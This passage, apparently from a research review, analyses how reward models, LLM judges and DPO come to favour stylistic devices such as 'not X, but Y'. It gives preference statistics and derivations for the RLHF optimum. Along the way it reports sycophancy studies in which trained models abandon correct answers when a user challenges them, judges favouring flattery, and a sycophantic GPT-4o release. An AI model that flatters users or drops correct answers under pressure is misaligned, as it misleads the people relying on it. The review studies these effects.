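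The advantage may still have little to do with contrast. The replacement clause only had to fit the space, so it may often have been less apt than the original, which came from the paper itself. Zamaraeva and colleagues acknowledge that a single replacement per sentence can't separate the effect of the contrastive form from that of the rejected alternative's content. In the 2019 sentences, only two of the four models clearly favoured the original, and Qwen3 1.7B favoured it in just 51% of cases. That could reflect the smaller sample or a difference in how recent papers use the phrase.

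Some evidence suggests that the scores conflict with a reader's taste. With clause length held constant, three of the four models gave a larger bonus to the 2026 clauses that annoyed reader A1 than to those A1 accepted. There was no such difference for the uses that annoyed A2. Only 40 of the sentences annoyed A1, and the tests were not corrected for multiple comparisons.

### Changing the order or removing the rejected alternative

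Peng and colleagues took model answers containing "not X, but Y" in Mandarin and reordered the sentence to "Y, not X", which changes the form but keeps both alternatives. In another version they kept only Y, which also removes the correction. Five open reward models then scored the complete answers.

For corrections that the team had classed as unneeded, the reward models FsfairX, Skywork and OffsetBias scored the original order higher in 68.3% to 76.8% of the comparisons that weren't ties. ArmoRM favoured the original order less strongly, and InternLM2 more often scored the reordered version higher.

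An edit can make an answer worse in other ways, so Peng and colleagues repeated the test on a stricter set. They had a language model called HY3 grade the answers on up to 24 aspects of general quality and kept only the pairs whose grades matched on every applicable aspect. This set includes both needed and unneeded corrections. The percentages below exclude ties, and the number of comparisons is in brackets.

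| Reward model | "Not X, but Y" beats "Y, not X" | "Not X, but Y" beats Y alone |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 78% (46) | 68% (57) |
| Skywork | 73% (41) | 69% (52) |
| OffsetBias | 73% (52) | 53% (55) |
| ArmoRM | 55% (44) | 69% (55) |
| InternLM2 | 36% (44) | 54% (52) |

The middle column compares word order, because "Y, not X" is also a corrective negation. The last column is closer to the complaint about chatbots, and three of the five models there clearly favoured the version with the rejected alternative. Only FsfairX and Skywork clearly favoured the original in both columns. InternLM2's 36% could easily be chance with so few comparisons.

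Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Lists to Emojis* that OffsetBias is a retrained version of FsfairX, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models would be. Similarly, the Skywork model comes from the same family as the four that Zamaraeva and colleagues tested. The results show that some widely used reward models favour corrective negation, but not how common this is among reward models. Only the companies behind commercial chatbots can run the test on the reward models they use.

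### LLM judges and the need for a correction

A good judge would favour a correction when the context calls for it and the plain statement otherwise. Peng and colleagues tested two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol, on the same kinds of edited answers. They instructed the judges to consider concision as well as correctness, helpfulness and relevance. Each judge saw every pair in both orders to cancel out any tendency to favour the answer shown first. They scored the results from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is a tie, 0.75 is a weak preference for the original and 1 is a strong one.

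Claude favoured the original over the plain statement about equally whether or not the correction was needed. Its average preference was 0.632 for needed corrections, 0.630 when nothing in the context had raised the rejected alternative, and 0.638 when the correction repeated a point the answer had already made. GPT-6.1-sol's preference was much weaker, at 0.519 where the context hadn't raised the alternative, and it didn't depend on need either. For both judges and both kinds of edit, the difference between needed corrections and those with no basis in the context was at most 0.005, and every 95% interval for the difference included zero.

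One of the answers, the commentary on Lionel Messi's World Cup title, rejects the idea that the title was just a win. The judge identified the flaw that makes this correction unnecessary, calling the sentence "slightly odd logically", but still preferred it to the reordered version because it "reads smoothly and passionately".

However, all the test answers originally contained the construction. A model had written each answer as a whole, so the edited versions may have read less smoothly. That would produce a preference for the originals whether or not they needed the construction. Adding the construction to answers that lacked it would test this. Another remedy is to rewrite both answers in each pair.

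### What people like and what evaluators add

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used the second remedy and also asked people to judge the same pairs. They studied length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one of these features, then rewrote the result to make a new plain version, so that both versions had been rewritten. In their example of jargon, a remark that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure becomes "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each pair, and there were 100 pairs for each feature.

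Four reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of the pairs. Disagreement was lowest for lists, at about 15%, because people liked lists too. For jargon and vagueness it exceeded 50%, which is worse than chance. People chose the flattering answer about half the time, and the reward models chose it at a similar rate, but three LLM judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of the pairs. Averaged over all five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

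The reward models' preference for jargon may have come from their training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the dataset used to train all four models. When only one response contained jargon, that response was the chosen one 54.4% of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5%. But when the researchers isolated jargon, people's preference for it was weaker than in the training data. Possibly jargon had often appeared in answers that were better for other reasons, and the reward models learned to credit the jargon itself. Alternatively, the jargon may just have been more conspicuous when isolated.

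Both people and machine judges prefer formatted answers, and the machines' preference is stronger. Zhang and colleagues analysed about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Bold text appeared in 7.6% of the preferred answers and 4.5% of the others, while lists appeared in 38.8% and 31.7%. Emoji use differed little, at 0.73% and 0.62%. In a separate collection judged by GPT-4, bold text appeared in 42.8% of the preferred answers and 16.8% of the others. The preferred answers were longer in both collections, and none of these figures is adjusted for length.

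Zhang and colleagues then removed one kind of formatting at a time from model answers, leaving everything else intact, and had several evaluators compare the two versions. They made 200 pairs for each kind of formatting. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the formatted version won, counting a tie as half a win.

| Evaluator | Bold | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (LLM judge) | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 |
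| FsfairX (reward model) | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 |
| OffsetBias (reward model) | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 |
| ArmoRM (reward model) | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 |
| Zephyr (implicit reward from DPO) | 37.5 | 50.0 | 26.5 |

Evaluators differ on formatting as much as they do on corrective negation. FsfairX strongly favoured bold text and usually penalised emojis, while GPT-4 Turbo favoured both. Zephyr's implicit reward, learned through DPO on UltraFeedback, favoured neither. An evaluator's preference for one device is therefore a poor guide to its response to another, so claims about corrective negation need to be tested separately.

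Most of the preferences for bold text are also larger than the highest preference the studies measured for corrective negation, which was 78%. They can outweigh content. In two examples from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 ranked one answer below another, then reversed the order when the lower-ranked answer had extra formatting.

### Whether the devices merely accompany better answers

These figures don't prove that people like the devices. Answers that contain "rather than" may more often weigh two options, and raters may reward the weighing regardless of the phrasing. The estimates from the four preference datasets adjust only for length, so they can't rule this out. Such an association can easily mislead, as in the Mandarin data, where the apparent preference disappeared after an adjustment for length and language.

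The experiment on overused words controls for more, because Llama Instruct wrote both abstracts in each pair, on the same topic and at the same length. It still wrote the two separately, however. Juzek and Ward found no obvious differences in style when they read through the abstracts, but they couldn't rule out that the listed words came with other devices, such as "It's not about X, it's about Y".

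Edited texts answer the objection better, but so far mainly for reward models. Reordering a sentence keeps both of its alternatives, and matching the quality grades removes many other differences, yet FsfairX, Skywork and OffsetBias still favoured "not X, but Y". None of the five studies asked people to choose between two versions of an answer that differed only in a corrective negation. The evidence that people favour the device is correlational, and the strongest correlation corresponds to winning about 58% of comparisons.

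The objection also does only limited damage to the wider hypothesis. It challenges the claim that raters like corrective negation for its own sake, but the jargon result suggests that a reward model may favour the device even if they don't. If corrective negation appears more often in the answers raters choose, for whatever reason, training on those choices could still lead the reward model to score it higher.

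## What a model can learn from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses

The LessWrong reply behind the hypothesis was mainly about this step, in which raters' choices become a learned reward. Its writer made a quick guess, without looking for evidence, that across a whole dataset a phrase like "it's not X, it's Y" appears at many different positions in the chosen responses and almost never in the rejected ones. A model trained on that contrast would then learn that the phrase is good at any point in a text.

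A model could plausibly learn a stylistic device from these contrasts because the same device can appear in answers to very different prompts. Advice to leave a notebook by the bed helps only in answers about diaries, but a corrective negation can end an answer about diaries, mortgages or volcanoes, so any training signal that favors it can build up across the dataset.

### The weight of a single device

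Suppose a reward model's only input is whether a response contains the device. It gives a score of $w$ to a response that does and 0 to one that doesn't. If both responses in a pair contain the device, or neither does, their scores are equal, and the Bradley–Terry model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred whatever $w$ is. Training on these pairs therefore doesn't affect $w$.

Let $n_{10}$ be the number of pairs in which only the chosen response has the device, and $n_{01}$ the number in which only the rejected response has it. Training looks for the $w$ that makes the raters' choices most probable, which means maximising

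$$n_{10}\log\sigma(w) + n_{01}\log\sigma(-w)$$

The maximum comes where $\sigma(w)$ equals $n_{10}/(n_{10}+n_{01})$, the share of these unequal pairs that the response with the device won. Solving for $w$ gives

$$w = \ln\frac{n_{10}}{n_{01}}$$

Suppose 40% of chosen responses and 5% of rejected ones have the device, and whether one response in a pair has it is independent of whether the other does. The chosen response alone has it in 0.40 × 0.95 = 38% of pairs, and the rejected response alone has it in 0.60 × 0.05 = 3%. The weight is ln(0.38/0.03), or about 2.54. The table shows two other cases.

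| Chosen with device | Rejected with device | Only chosen has it | Only rejected has it | Weight $w$ | Predicted wins against a response without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 38% | 3% | 2.54 | 93% |
| 40% | 35% | 26% | 21% | 0.21 | 55% |
| 4% | 0.5% | 3.98% | 0.48% | 2.12 | 89% |

The device is equally common in the chosen responses of the first two rows, but its weight is more than 90% lower in the second row, where the device is almost as common in the rejected responses. In the last row, the device is rare in both chosen and rejected responses, but its weight is still large. If the rejected responses never contained the device, $n_{01}$ would be zero and no finite weight would be best, because the loss would keep falling as $w$ grew. In that case, $w$ would grow until training ended or a penalty stopped it.

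Public preference data look much more like the middle row. Zamaraeva and colleagues found a length-adjusted odds ratio of 1.37 for "rather than" in HelpSteer2, which corresponds to a weight of 0.31. The 54.4% win rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues reported for jargon corresponds to 0.18, and even their 65.5% for lists corresponds to 0.64. The claim that rejected responses almost never contain the devices therefore doesn't fit the datasets anyone has checked. The argument needs the weaker premise that chosen responses contain the devices slightly but consistently more often, and that optimisation amplifies this difference.

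### Credit for a device that accompanies quality

The formula counts wins regardless of why a response won. Suppose every pair contains one clear response and one muddled one, and raters choose the clear one 80% of the time. They don't care about corrective negation, but 60% of clear responses contain it, compared with 20% of muddled ones. The device then appears only in the chosen response in 40% of pairs and only in the rejected response in 16%. A reward model whose only input is whether each response contains the device gives it a weight of ln(0.40/0.16), or 0.92. The model therefore predicts that a response with the device will beat one without it 71% of the time.

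A model that could also recognise clarity perfectly would give clarity a weight of 1.39 and the device a weight of zero. But if the model identifies the clearer response only three times in four, and its mistakes are unrelated to the device, the best-fitting weight for the device is still 0.78.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, treat the problem more generally. They analyse DPO on a simplified language model that scores a response by a weighted sum of its features. In this setting DPO is logistic regression on the differences between the chosen and rejected responses' features, and any feature that is more common on average in the chosen responses gains weight from the first update. With one feature for quality ($c$) and one for the device ($s$), their approximate solution for the change in the device's weight reduces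 to

$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\,\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2}$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are the average differences, chosen minus rejected, in quality and in use of the device. $\Sigma_{cc}$ and $\Sigma_{ss}$ are the averages of the squared differences, and $\Sigma_{cs}$ is the average product of the two differences. The approximation holds while the model's scores for the two responses are close.

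Moya and colleagues conclude that the device generally gets a nonzero weight if it is more common in chosen responses or if differences in the device go together with differences in quality. The exception is when the device doesn't help to predict the raters' choices beyond what the model's own measure of quality already predicts, in which case its weight is zero. In the example about clarity, $\Sigma_{cc}$ is 1, $\mu_s$ is 0.24, $\Sigma_{cs}$ is 0.40 and $\mu_c$ is 0.60, so the numerator is 0.24 − 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.

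That could still happen often, since a language model has no ready-made measure of quality. To test this, Moya and colleagues had a language model choose between invented hotels. A hotel's real value depended on features such as price, distance and rating, but in the training pairs the better hotel also tended to differ in irrelevant ways, such as the size of its lobby. After DPO, the model picked the better hotel 92% of the time on similar pairs. Its accuracy fell to 74% when the irrelevant details were no longer correlated with value, and to 64% when the correlation was reversed. The model relied partly on the irrelevant details even though it always had the features that determined value.

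More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Doubling the dataset doubles both counts in the formula for $w$, so their ratio stays the same. Moya and colleagues found the same with a small neural network, whose accuracy on reversed pairs stayed near 25% regardless of how many training pairs it had. However, the researchers built strong correlations into all these tests, so the results don't show how much credit a device gets from ordinary preference data.

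*The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment with more ordinary data, in which a small Gemma 2 model was trained on the UltraFeedback pairs. Training could change the model's behavior only through a set of interpretable features. It reduced the training loss mostly through features related to presentation, and relied less on features for concepts such as honesty. The model became less coherent after training, and switching off the style features partly restored its coherence.

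### One label for a whole response

Even a careful rater's label gives the reward model very little information. In the pair about keeping a diary, the label doesn't show whether the rater preferred the chosen response for its advice about the notebook by the bed or for its closing line, "it's a conversation with yourself." DPO raises the probability of the chosen response as a whole, so its first update gives every token in that response the same weight. The model can learn to separate the advice from the flourish only from other pairs, in which a response with good advice and no flourish wins, or one with poor advice and a closing flourish loses.

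In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) trained a model on new documents and then used DPO to help it recall them. The chosen response was a reference answer, and the rejected one was the model's own answer to the same question. About two thirds of the model's answers agreed with the reference on the facts, so in most pairs the main difference was style. DPO made the correct answers less likely along with their wording, and accuracy didn't improve. Accuracy improved when the researchers reversed the preference in the pairs that differed only in style and weighted those pairs to cancel the stylistic signal.

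A rater could also say why a response won. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) tested this in robotics. Methods that learned from preferences alone improved only slightly as the number of comparisons rose from 200 to 2,000, because the extra comparisons reinforced the same irrelevant features. A method that also used the stated reasons kept improving.

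### What happens when the contrast changes

If the contrast matters more than the chosen text, swapping or removing the rejected responses should change what a model learns. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, using sycophantic agreement, a habit of content rather than style. They asked models 1,000 factual questions that the models could answer correctly, challenged each answer with a remark such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often the models switched to a wrong answer.

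The open model OLMo 3 7B was sycophantic 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. In about half of its preference pairs, a large Qwen3 model wrote the chosen response and a very small one wrote the rejected response. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the small model's responses became the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

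They then trained 15 more models on responses from different pairs of teachers. The natural logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. This closely resembles the weight formula, because when a device is rare in both sets of responses, $w$ is roughly the logarithm of the ratio between its two rates. But the larger teachers were often the more sycophantic ones, so other differences between large and small models may account for part of the correlation.

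SFT on the same chosen responses, without the rejected ones, increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. Six other methods that learn from good and bad responses increased it at least as much as DPO. A model can therefore learn a good deal from what the rejected responses lack.

One result doesn't fit the simple account of the LessWrong reply, because the pairs contained no visible sycophancy. Only 11 of them involved a user correcting a fact, and none of these showed sycophancy. An LLM judge found agreement with the user's view in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. Filtering out up to 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible made little difference. The signal was apparently spread thinly over the whole dataset, in unidentified differences between the teachers' writing.

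If stylistic devices can spread in the same way, counting them in chosen and rejected responses could underestimate what a model learns. A teacher that uses corrective negation heavily in essays might pass on the habit through answers that contain none. The weight formula would then be a poor guide to the size of the effect. Blank and colleagues studied only sycophancy, so this possibility still needs to be tested.

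### Whether a model can learn when a device is appropriate

A reward model with a single weight for a device adjusts the score by the same amount wherever the device appears. Real reward models take the prompt and the whole response as input, so they could learn to reward a correction when a user has the facts wrong and penalise it in a recipe. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses a reward that can take any form. The paper is about agreement with a user's false belief, but the mathematics applies to any trait that a response either has or lacks.

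Only mixed pairs, in which one response has the trait and the other doesn't, can create a gap between the average rewards of responses with and without the trait. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, the trait earns a higher average reward exactly when its average log-odds of winning a mixed pair are above zero. A trait can win most mixed pairs and still fall below zero. Suppose a response with corrective negation has a 60% chance of winning in nine out of ten mixed pairs, but only a 1% chance in the tenth, where the device is badly out of place. It wins 54% of mixed pairs overall, so a reward model with a single weight for the device would reward it. But the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, which is slightly below zero. A flexible reward model would give most responses with the device a small bonus and the misplaced ones a heavy penalty.

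There is some evidence that reward models respond to context. Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts that expressed a false belief. For each prompt, they had public reward models score 64 responses that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The corrections scored higher on average for most of the prompts, while the agreeing responses scored higher for roughly 30% to 40%.

But a model that can use context won't necessarily do so. The LLM judges that Peng and colleagues tested preferred corrective negation by the same margin whether or not the answer needed it. In the sycophancy data, when only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, that response was chosen 10.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% when the premise was true. The labels favoured agreeing with users only when they were right, yet the trained model gave up correct answers more often. *Preference Learning for AI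 Alignment* (2025) argues that strong correlations between features of the responses can ruin a reward model's performance on new kinds of data, and that changes to the model's design can only partly compensate.

### One use or many

Whether a reward for a device leads a model to repeat it depends on how the reward treats later uses. If the reward depends only on whether the device appears in a response, the first use adds $w$ and later uses add nothing, so training doesn't favor more than one. If every use adds $w$, a response with $k$ uses gets $kw$, and another use always increases the reward. Raters might also like the first use and dislike later ones.

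Distinguishing these possibilities requires pairs with several uses of the device, not pairs in which one response has a single use and the other has none. The table shows how often the response with more uses should win if the first use is worth 0.21, the weight from the middle row of the earlier example. In the last column, each further use subtracts 0.21.

| Uses in the two responses | Reward for presence | Reward for each use | One welcome, more unwelcome |
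|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 4 and 0 | 55% | 70% | 40% |
| 4 and 1 | 50% | 65% | 35% |

The most useful pairs are those in the last row, where both responses have the device. The two responses in each pair should be similar in length and quality. Zamaraeva and colleagues recorded only whether each response contained a pattern, so their odds ratios are compatible with all three columns.

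Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, did vary the number of uses. They paired safe responses with unsafe ones, always marked the safe one as chosen, and inserted different numbers of one emoji into each. The safe response usually had more emojis in the training pairs and fewer in the test pairs. Even after the researchers added 500 extra pairs designed to weaken the link, the model preferred the safe response only 59% to 68% of the time, depending on how they selected those pairs. The model had evidently learned something from the emojis, but to show that it was counting them, the researchers would need to report separately on pairs in which both responses had some.

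DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, which gives some reason to expect it to reward each use of a device. If a model has become more likely to write "rather than" at every opportunity, each occurrence adds a little to the total. The model could learn to use the phrase less after its first occurrence, because each token's probability depends on the text before it, but the training pairs would have to favor that pattern.

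The papers that GPT-6-sol wrote are also evidence against a reward that depends only on whether a device appears. At the model's measured rate, a first draft of average length uses "rather than" about 12 times. A reward for the first use alone would not explain the other 11, unless the model treats each passage of a long paper much like a new response.

### The cost of repetition

Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that pairwise labels reflect the benefit of a disavowal in a single response but not the harm of repeating it across a text or a literature. Suppose readers grow tired of a device as it becomes more widespread. Every response containing it then becomes less valuable, but a rater who sees one pair can't tell how widespread the device has become.

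Raters can, however, see repetition within a single response. Anyone comparing the two passages about community gardens would probably notice three corrections in 44 words. But a given phrase may rarely repeat within a short answer. The 2026 papers use "rather than" about once per 1,000 words. If 300-word answers used it at the same rate and the uses fell at random, 26% of answers would contain it and fewer than 4% would contain it more than once. A 6,000-word paper would contain it six times on average. Raters of short answers would therefore have few chances to penalise a degree of repetition that readers of papers see regularly.

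It is less certain that repetition itself annoys people. In the annoyance study, "rather than" was no more likely to annoy either reader when another contrast was nearby. Reader A1 felt increasingly irritated as the labelling went on, but A1's rate of "annoying" labels stayed flat. The readers saw only three sentences at a time, which is too little to judge how much a habit annoys someone over a whole paper.

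Raters also remember wording they have seen elsewhere, which may be why "nuanced" seemed to put people off in Juzek and Ward's experiment. If so, labels can reflect weariness with a device, but only in new comparisons made after it has become notorious. Labels collected earlier would still reward it. To find out how the harm from repetition builds up, Zamaraeva and colleagues propose asking readers to judge whole papers, which few preference datasets for chatbots would resemble.

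## How optimisation turns a small reward into a high rate

Researchers have measured only slight preferences for these devices. In the public datasets, a response with "rather than" beats one of equal length without it at most 58% of the time. Yet when GPT-6-sol wrote papers from 2019 abstracts, it used the phrase 18 times as often as the original papers did. The third step of the hypothesis has to explain how such a small preference could produce such a large increase, and the mathematics of the RLHF objective offers an answer.

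### The optimum of the RLHF objective

For a single prompt $x$, the objective is the average reward minus the KL penalty. A little rearranging turns it into

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

where

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

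and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The model in training, $\pi$, now appears only in the last KL divergence. That divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible model. Rafailov and colleagues start from this result when they derive DPO.

The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* interprets this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

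Now suppose that the device adds $w$ to a response's reward, and that responses with and without it earn the same rewards otherwise. Adding up the probabilities in each group gives

$$\text{odds of the device after training} = \text{odds before} \times e^{w/\beta}$$

If raters choose the response with the device with probability $q$, the Bradley–Terry model gives $w = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. Tuning therefore multiplies the odds that the model uses the device by $\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$. When $\beta$ is 0.1, a common setting for DPO, this factor is the raters' odds raised to the tenth power.

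Juzek and Ward's figure of 52.4% for overused words can serve as an example of a slight preference, although their experiment couldn't rule out 50%. This preference gives a $w$ of $\ln(0.524/0.476)$, or about 0.096. If the reference model uses the device in 20% of its responses, the odds start at 0.25. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds are multiplied by $e^{0.96}$, or 2.61. This raises them to 0.65, a rate of 39.5%. Halving $\beta$ squares the factor and brings the rate to 63%. The table shows the results for other preferences, all starting from 20%.

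| Raters choose the device | $w$ | Rate at β = 1 | Rate at β = 0.1 | Rate at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52.4% | 0.096 | 22% | 39.5% | 63% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 23% | 65% | 93% |
| 58% | 0.32 | 26% | 86% | 99% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 37% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

The KL penalty does little to prevent such a change. Moving from 20% to 39.5% adds 0.1 to the divergence, which is a penalty of 0.01 when $\beta$ is 0.1. The same change increases the reward by about 0.019.

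The same exponent also magnifies measurement errors. Juzek and Ward's plausible range for the preference runs from 49% to 55%. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, a preference of 49% would reduce a 20% rate to 14%, while one of 55% would raise it to 65%. The four public datasets also disagree widely. Their odds ratios for "rather than", raised to the tenth power, are 23 and 8.6 for the two judged by people, and 0.9 and 2.4 for the two judged by language models. When a device is rare, its rate grows by nearly the same factor as its odds, so an 18-fold rise would require a preference of about 57%. Only one of the four datasets shows a preference that strong. This comparison also assumes that the reference model started at the human rate, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it did, or which $\beta$ the company used.

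Values of $\beta$ from different projects are hard to compare because the result depends only on $w/\beta$. Doubling every score from the reward model has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

### Several uses in one text

Rewarding each use leads to repetition even if no rater ever compared one use with three. For example, each sentence in a five-sentence passage might have an independent 20% chance of containing a corrective negation under the reference model. If every use adds $w$, the total reward is a sum over sentences, and the optimum applies the same calculation to each sentence. If the reward instead depends only on whether the passage contains the device, the optimum makes passages without it less common. Among passages that contain it, the proportions with one, two or more uses stay the same. The table uses the 52.4% preference.

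| | Before training | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward for each use** | | | |
| Average number of uses | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Chance of three or more | 6% | 31% | 73% |
| **Reward for presence only** | | | |
| Average number of uses | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Chance of three or more | 6% | 7% | 8% |

The invented passage about community gardens, with its three corrections, would be unusual for the reference model but ordinary for a model trained on the per-use reward with a small $\beta$. The exact numbers would differ in real text because sentences aren't independent. A writer who has just used a figure of speech may avoid it in the next sentence or be more likely to use it again.

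### Assumptions and early stopping

These calculations assume that the device is unrelated to everything else the reward depends on. If it tends to accompany good answers, its rate can rise even when $w$ is zero. In the earlier example, 60% of clear responses and 20% of muddled ones contained the device, so a reference model that wrote equal numbers of each would use it in 40% of its responses. A reward for clarity alone could make nearly every response clear, which would raise the device's rate to about 60%, its rate among clear responses, but no higher. Clarity could therefore account for a moderate rise, but an 18-fold rise would need a device that was already common in the best answers.

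The formula also assumes that the probability of every response can be adjusted freely, and it describes the end of training. A real model changes its behaviour through shared parameters, over a limited number of steps. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses an idealised learner that maximises average reward without a penalty. The logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities then changes linearly, so with enough training, an outcome with even slightly higher reward crowds out the other. The KL penalty opposes this pressure without removing it, and developers have to tune the penalty.

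With the penalty, the shift in the device's log-odds levels off at $w/\beta$. Stopping training when the shift is half that size would give a rate of 29% instead of 39.5% for the 52.4% preference, but still about 95% for the 70% preference. Early stopping therefore reduces the rate more when the preference is weak.

When developers stop training depends on what they measure. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert describes an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgment and labelled the training data for smaller reward models. As a language model trained against one of the smaller models, its score from that model kept rising, while its score from the larger model peaked and then fell. A developer who saved the checkpoint at the peak would avoid the worst of the decline.

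But a checkpoint chosen for general quality can still have an inflated rate of corrective negation if no test measures that rate. Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o and withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert, the offline benchmarks looked good and users in trials preferred the new model. Expert testers thought it "felt off", but none of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy.

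### What DPO raises and lowers

In DPO, the push on a device comes directly from the preference pairs. Write $m$ for the margin in the DPO loss, which is $\beta$ times the gain in the chosen response's log-probability since the start of training, minus $\beta$ times the rejected one's gain. With $\theta$ for the model's parameters, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\, \sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

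The two terms in the inner brackets raise the probability of the chosen response $y_w$ and lower that of the rejected response $y_l$. If both responses open with the same words, the terms cancel for those words, so the model learns only from the first word that differs onward.

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ sets the strength of the push. It is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 at a margin of 1, and 0.007 at a margin of 5. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, treat a margin of 5 as the point where a pair has nearly stopped contributing, since the push is then about 1% of its initial strength. In the pair about keeping a diary, the model might quickly learn to favour the practical advice. The margin would then grow, leaving little further push towards the closing flourish. If the flourish were easier to learn, it would account for most of the margin's growth instead.

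In DPO, pairs with opposite preferences limit how far the device's probability moves. Suppose the two responses in every pair differ only in the device, and raters chose the one with the device 52.4% of the time. Each pair where the device won pushes its probability up with strength $\sigma(-m)$, and each pair where it lost pushes it down with strength $\sigma(m)$. The total upward and downward pushes balance when $\sigma(m)$ is 0.524, so $m$ equals $w$ and the device's log-odds have moved by $w/\beta$. DPO therefore gives the same 39.5% as RLHF.

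In practice, the push from a pair doesn't always fade as expected when its margin grows. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, finds that the downward push on a rejected response can stay disproportionately large even when the response is already easy to dismiss and the loss is small.

### When the chosen response also becomes less likely

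DPO rewards a wider gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses, and the gap can widen while both become less likely. If the chosen response's log-probability falls by 10 and the rejected one's by 60, the loss falls even though the chosen response has become about 22,000 times less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may not appear in any preference pair.

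Razin and colleagues reproduced the effect with single-token answers. They first trained three models to give the preferred answer to statements the models could agree or disagree with, then ran DPO on a single prompt. Each figure is the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preferred over | Probability of preferred answer | Some answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" |
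| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", "yes" |

A shift in probability from "Yes" to "yes" is harmless, but a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" sometimes became more likely to answer "Yes". Razin and colleagues attribute this to how similarly the model represents "No" and "Never". Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" removes much of their shared meaning, and the remaining direction can point towards a token with the opposite meaning. A similar effect occurs with longer responses. When the team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

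This makes effects on style harder to predict, because two versions of an answer that differ only in a corrective negation are very similar. Training a model to prefer the plain version might make both less likely and a third wording, such as one with "rather than", more likely. No study has checked which wordings gain probability in such a case.

### Squeezing towards the likeliest words

Ren and Sutherland identify a more systematic destination for the lost probability. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. In the simplest case, lowering the log-probability of a rejected token raises the logit of every other token in proportion to that token's current probability. The likeliest token gains most. One step of an invented example shows the result:

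| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 71% |
| B | 25% | 21% |
| C | 10% | 7% |
| Rejected token | 5% | 1% |

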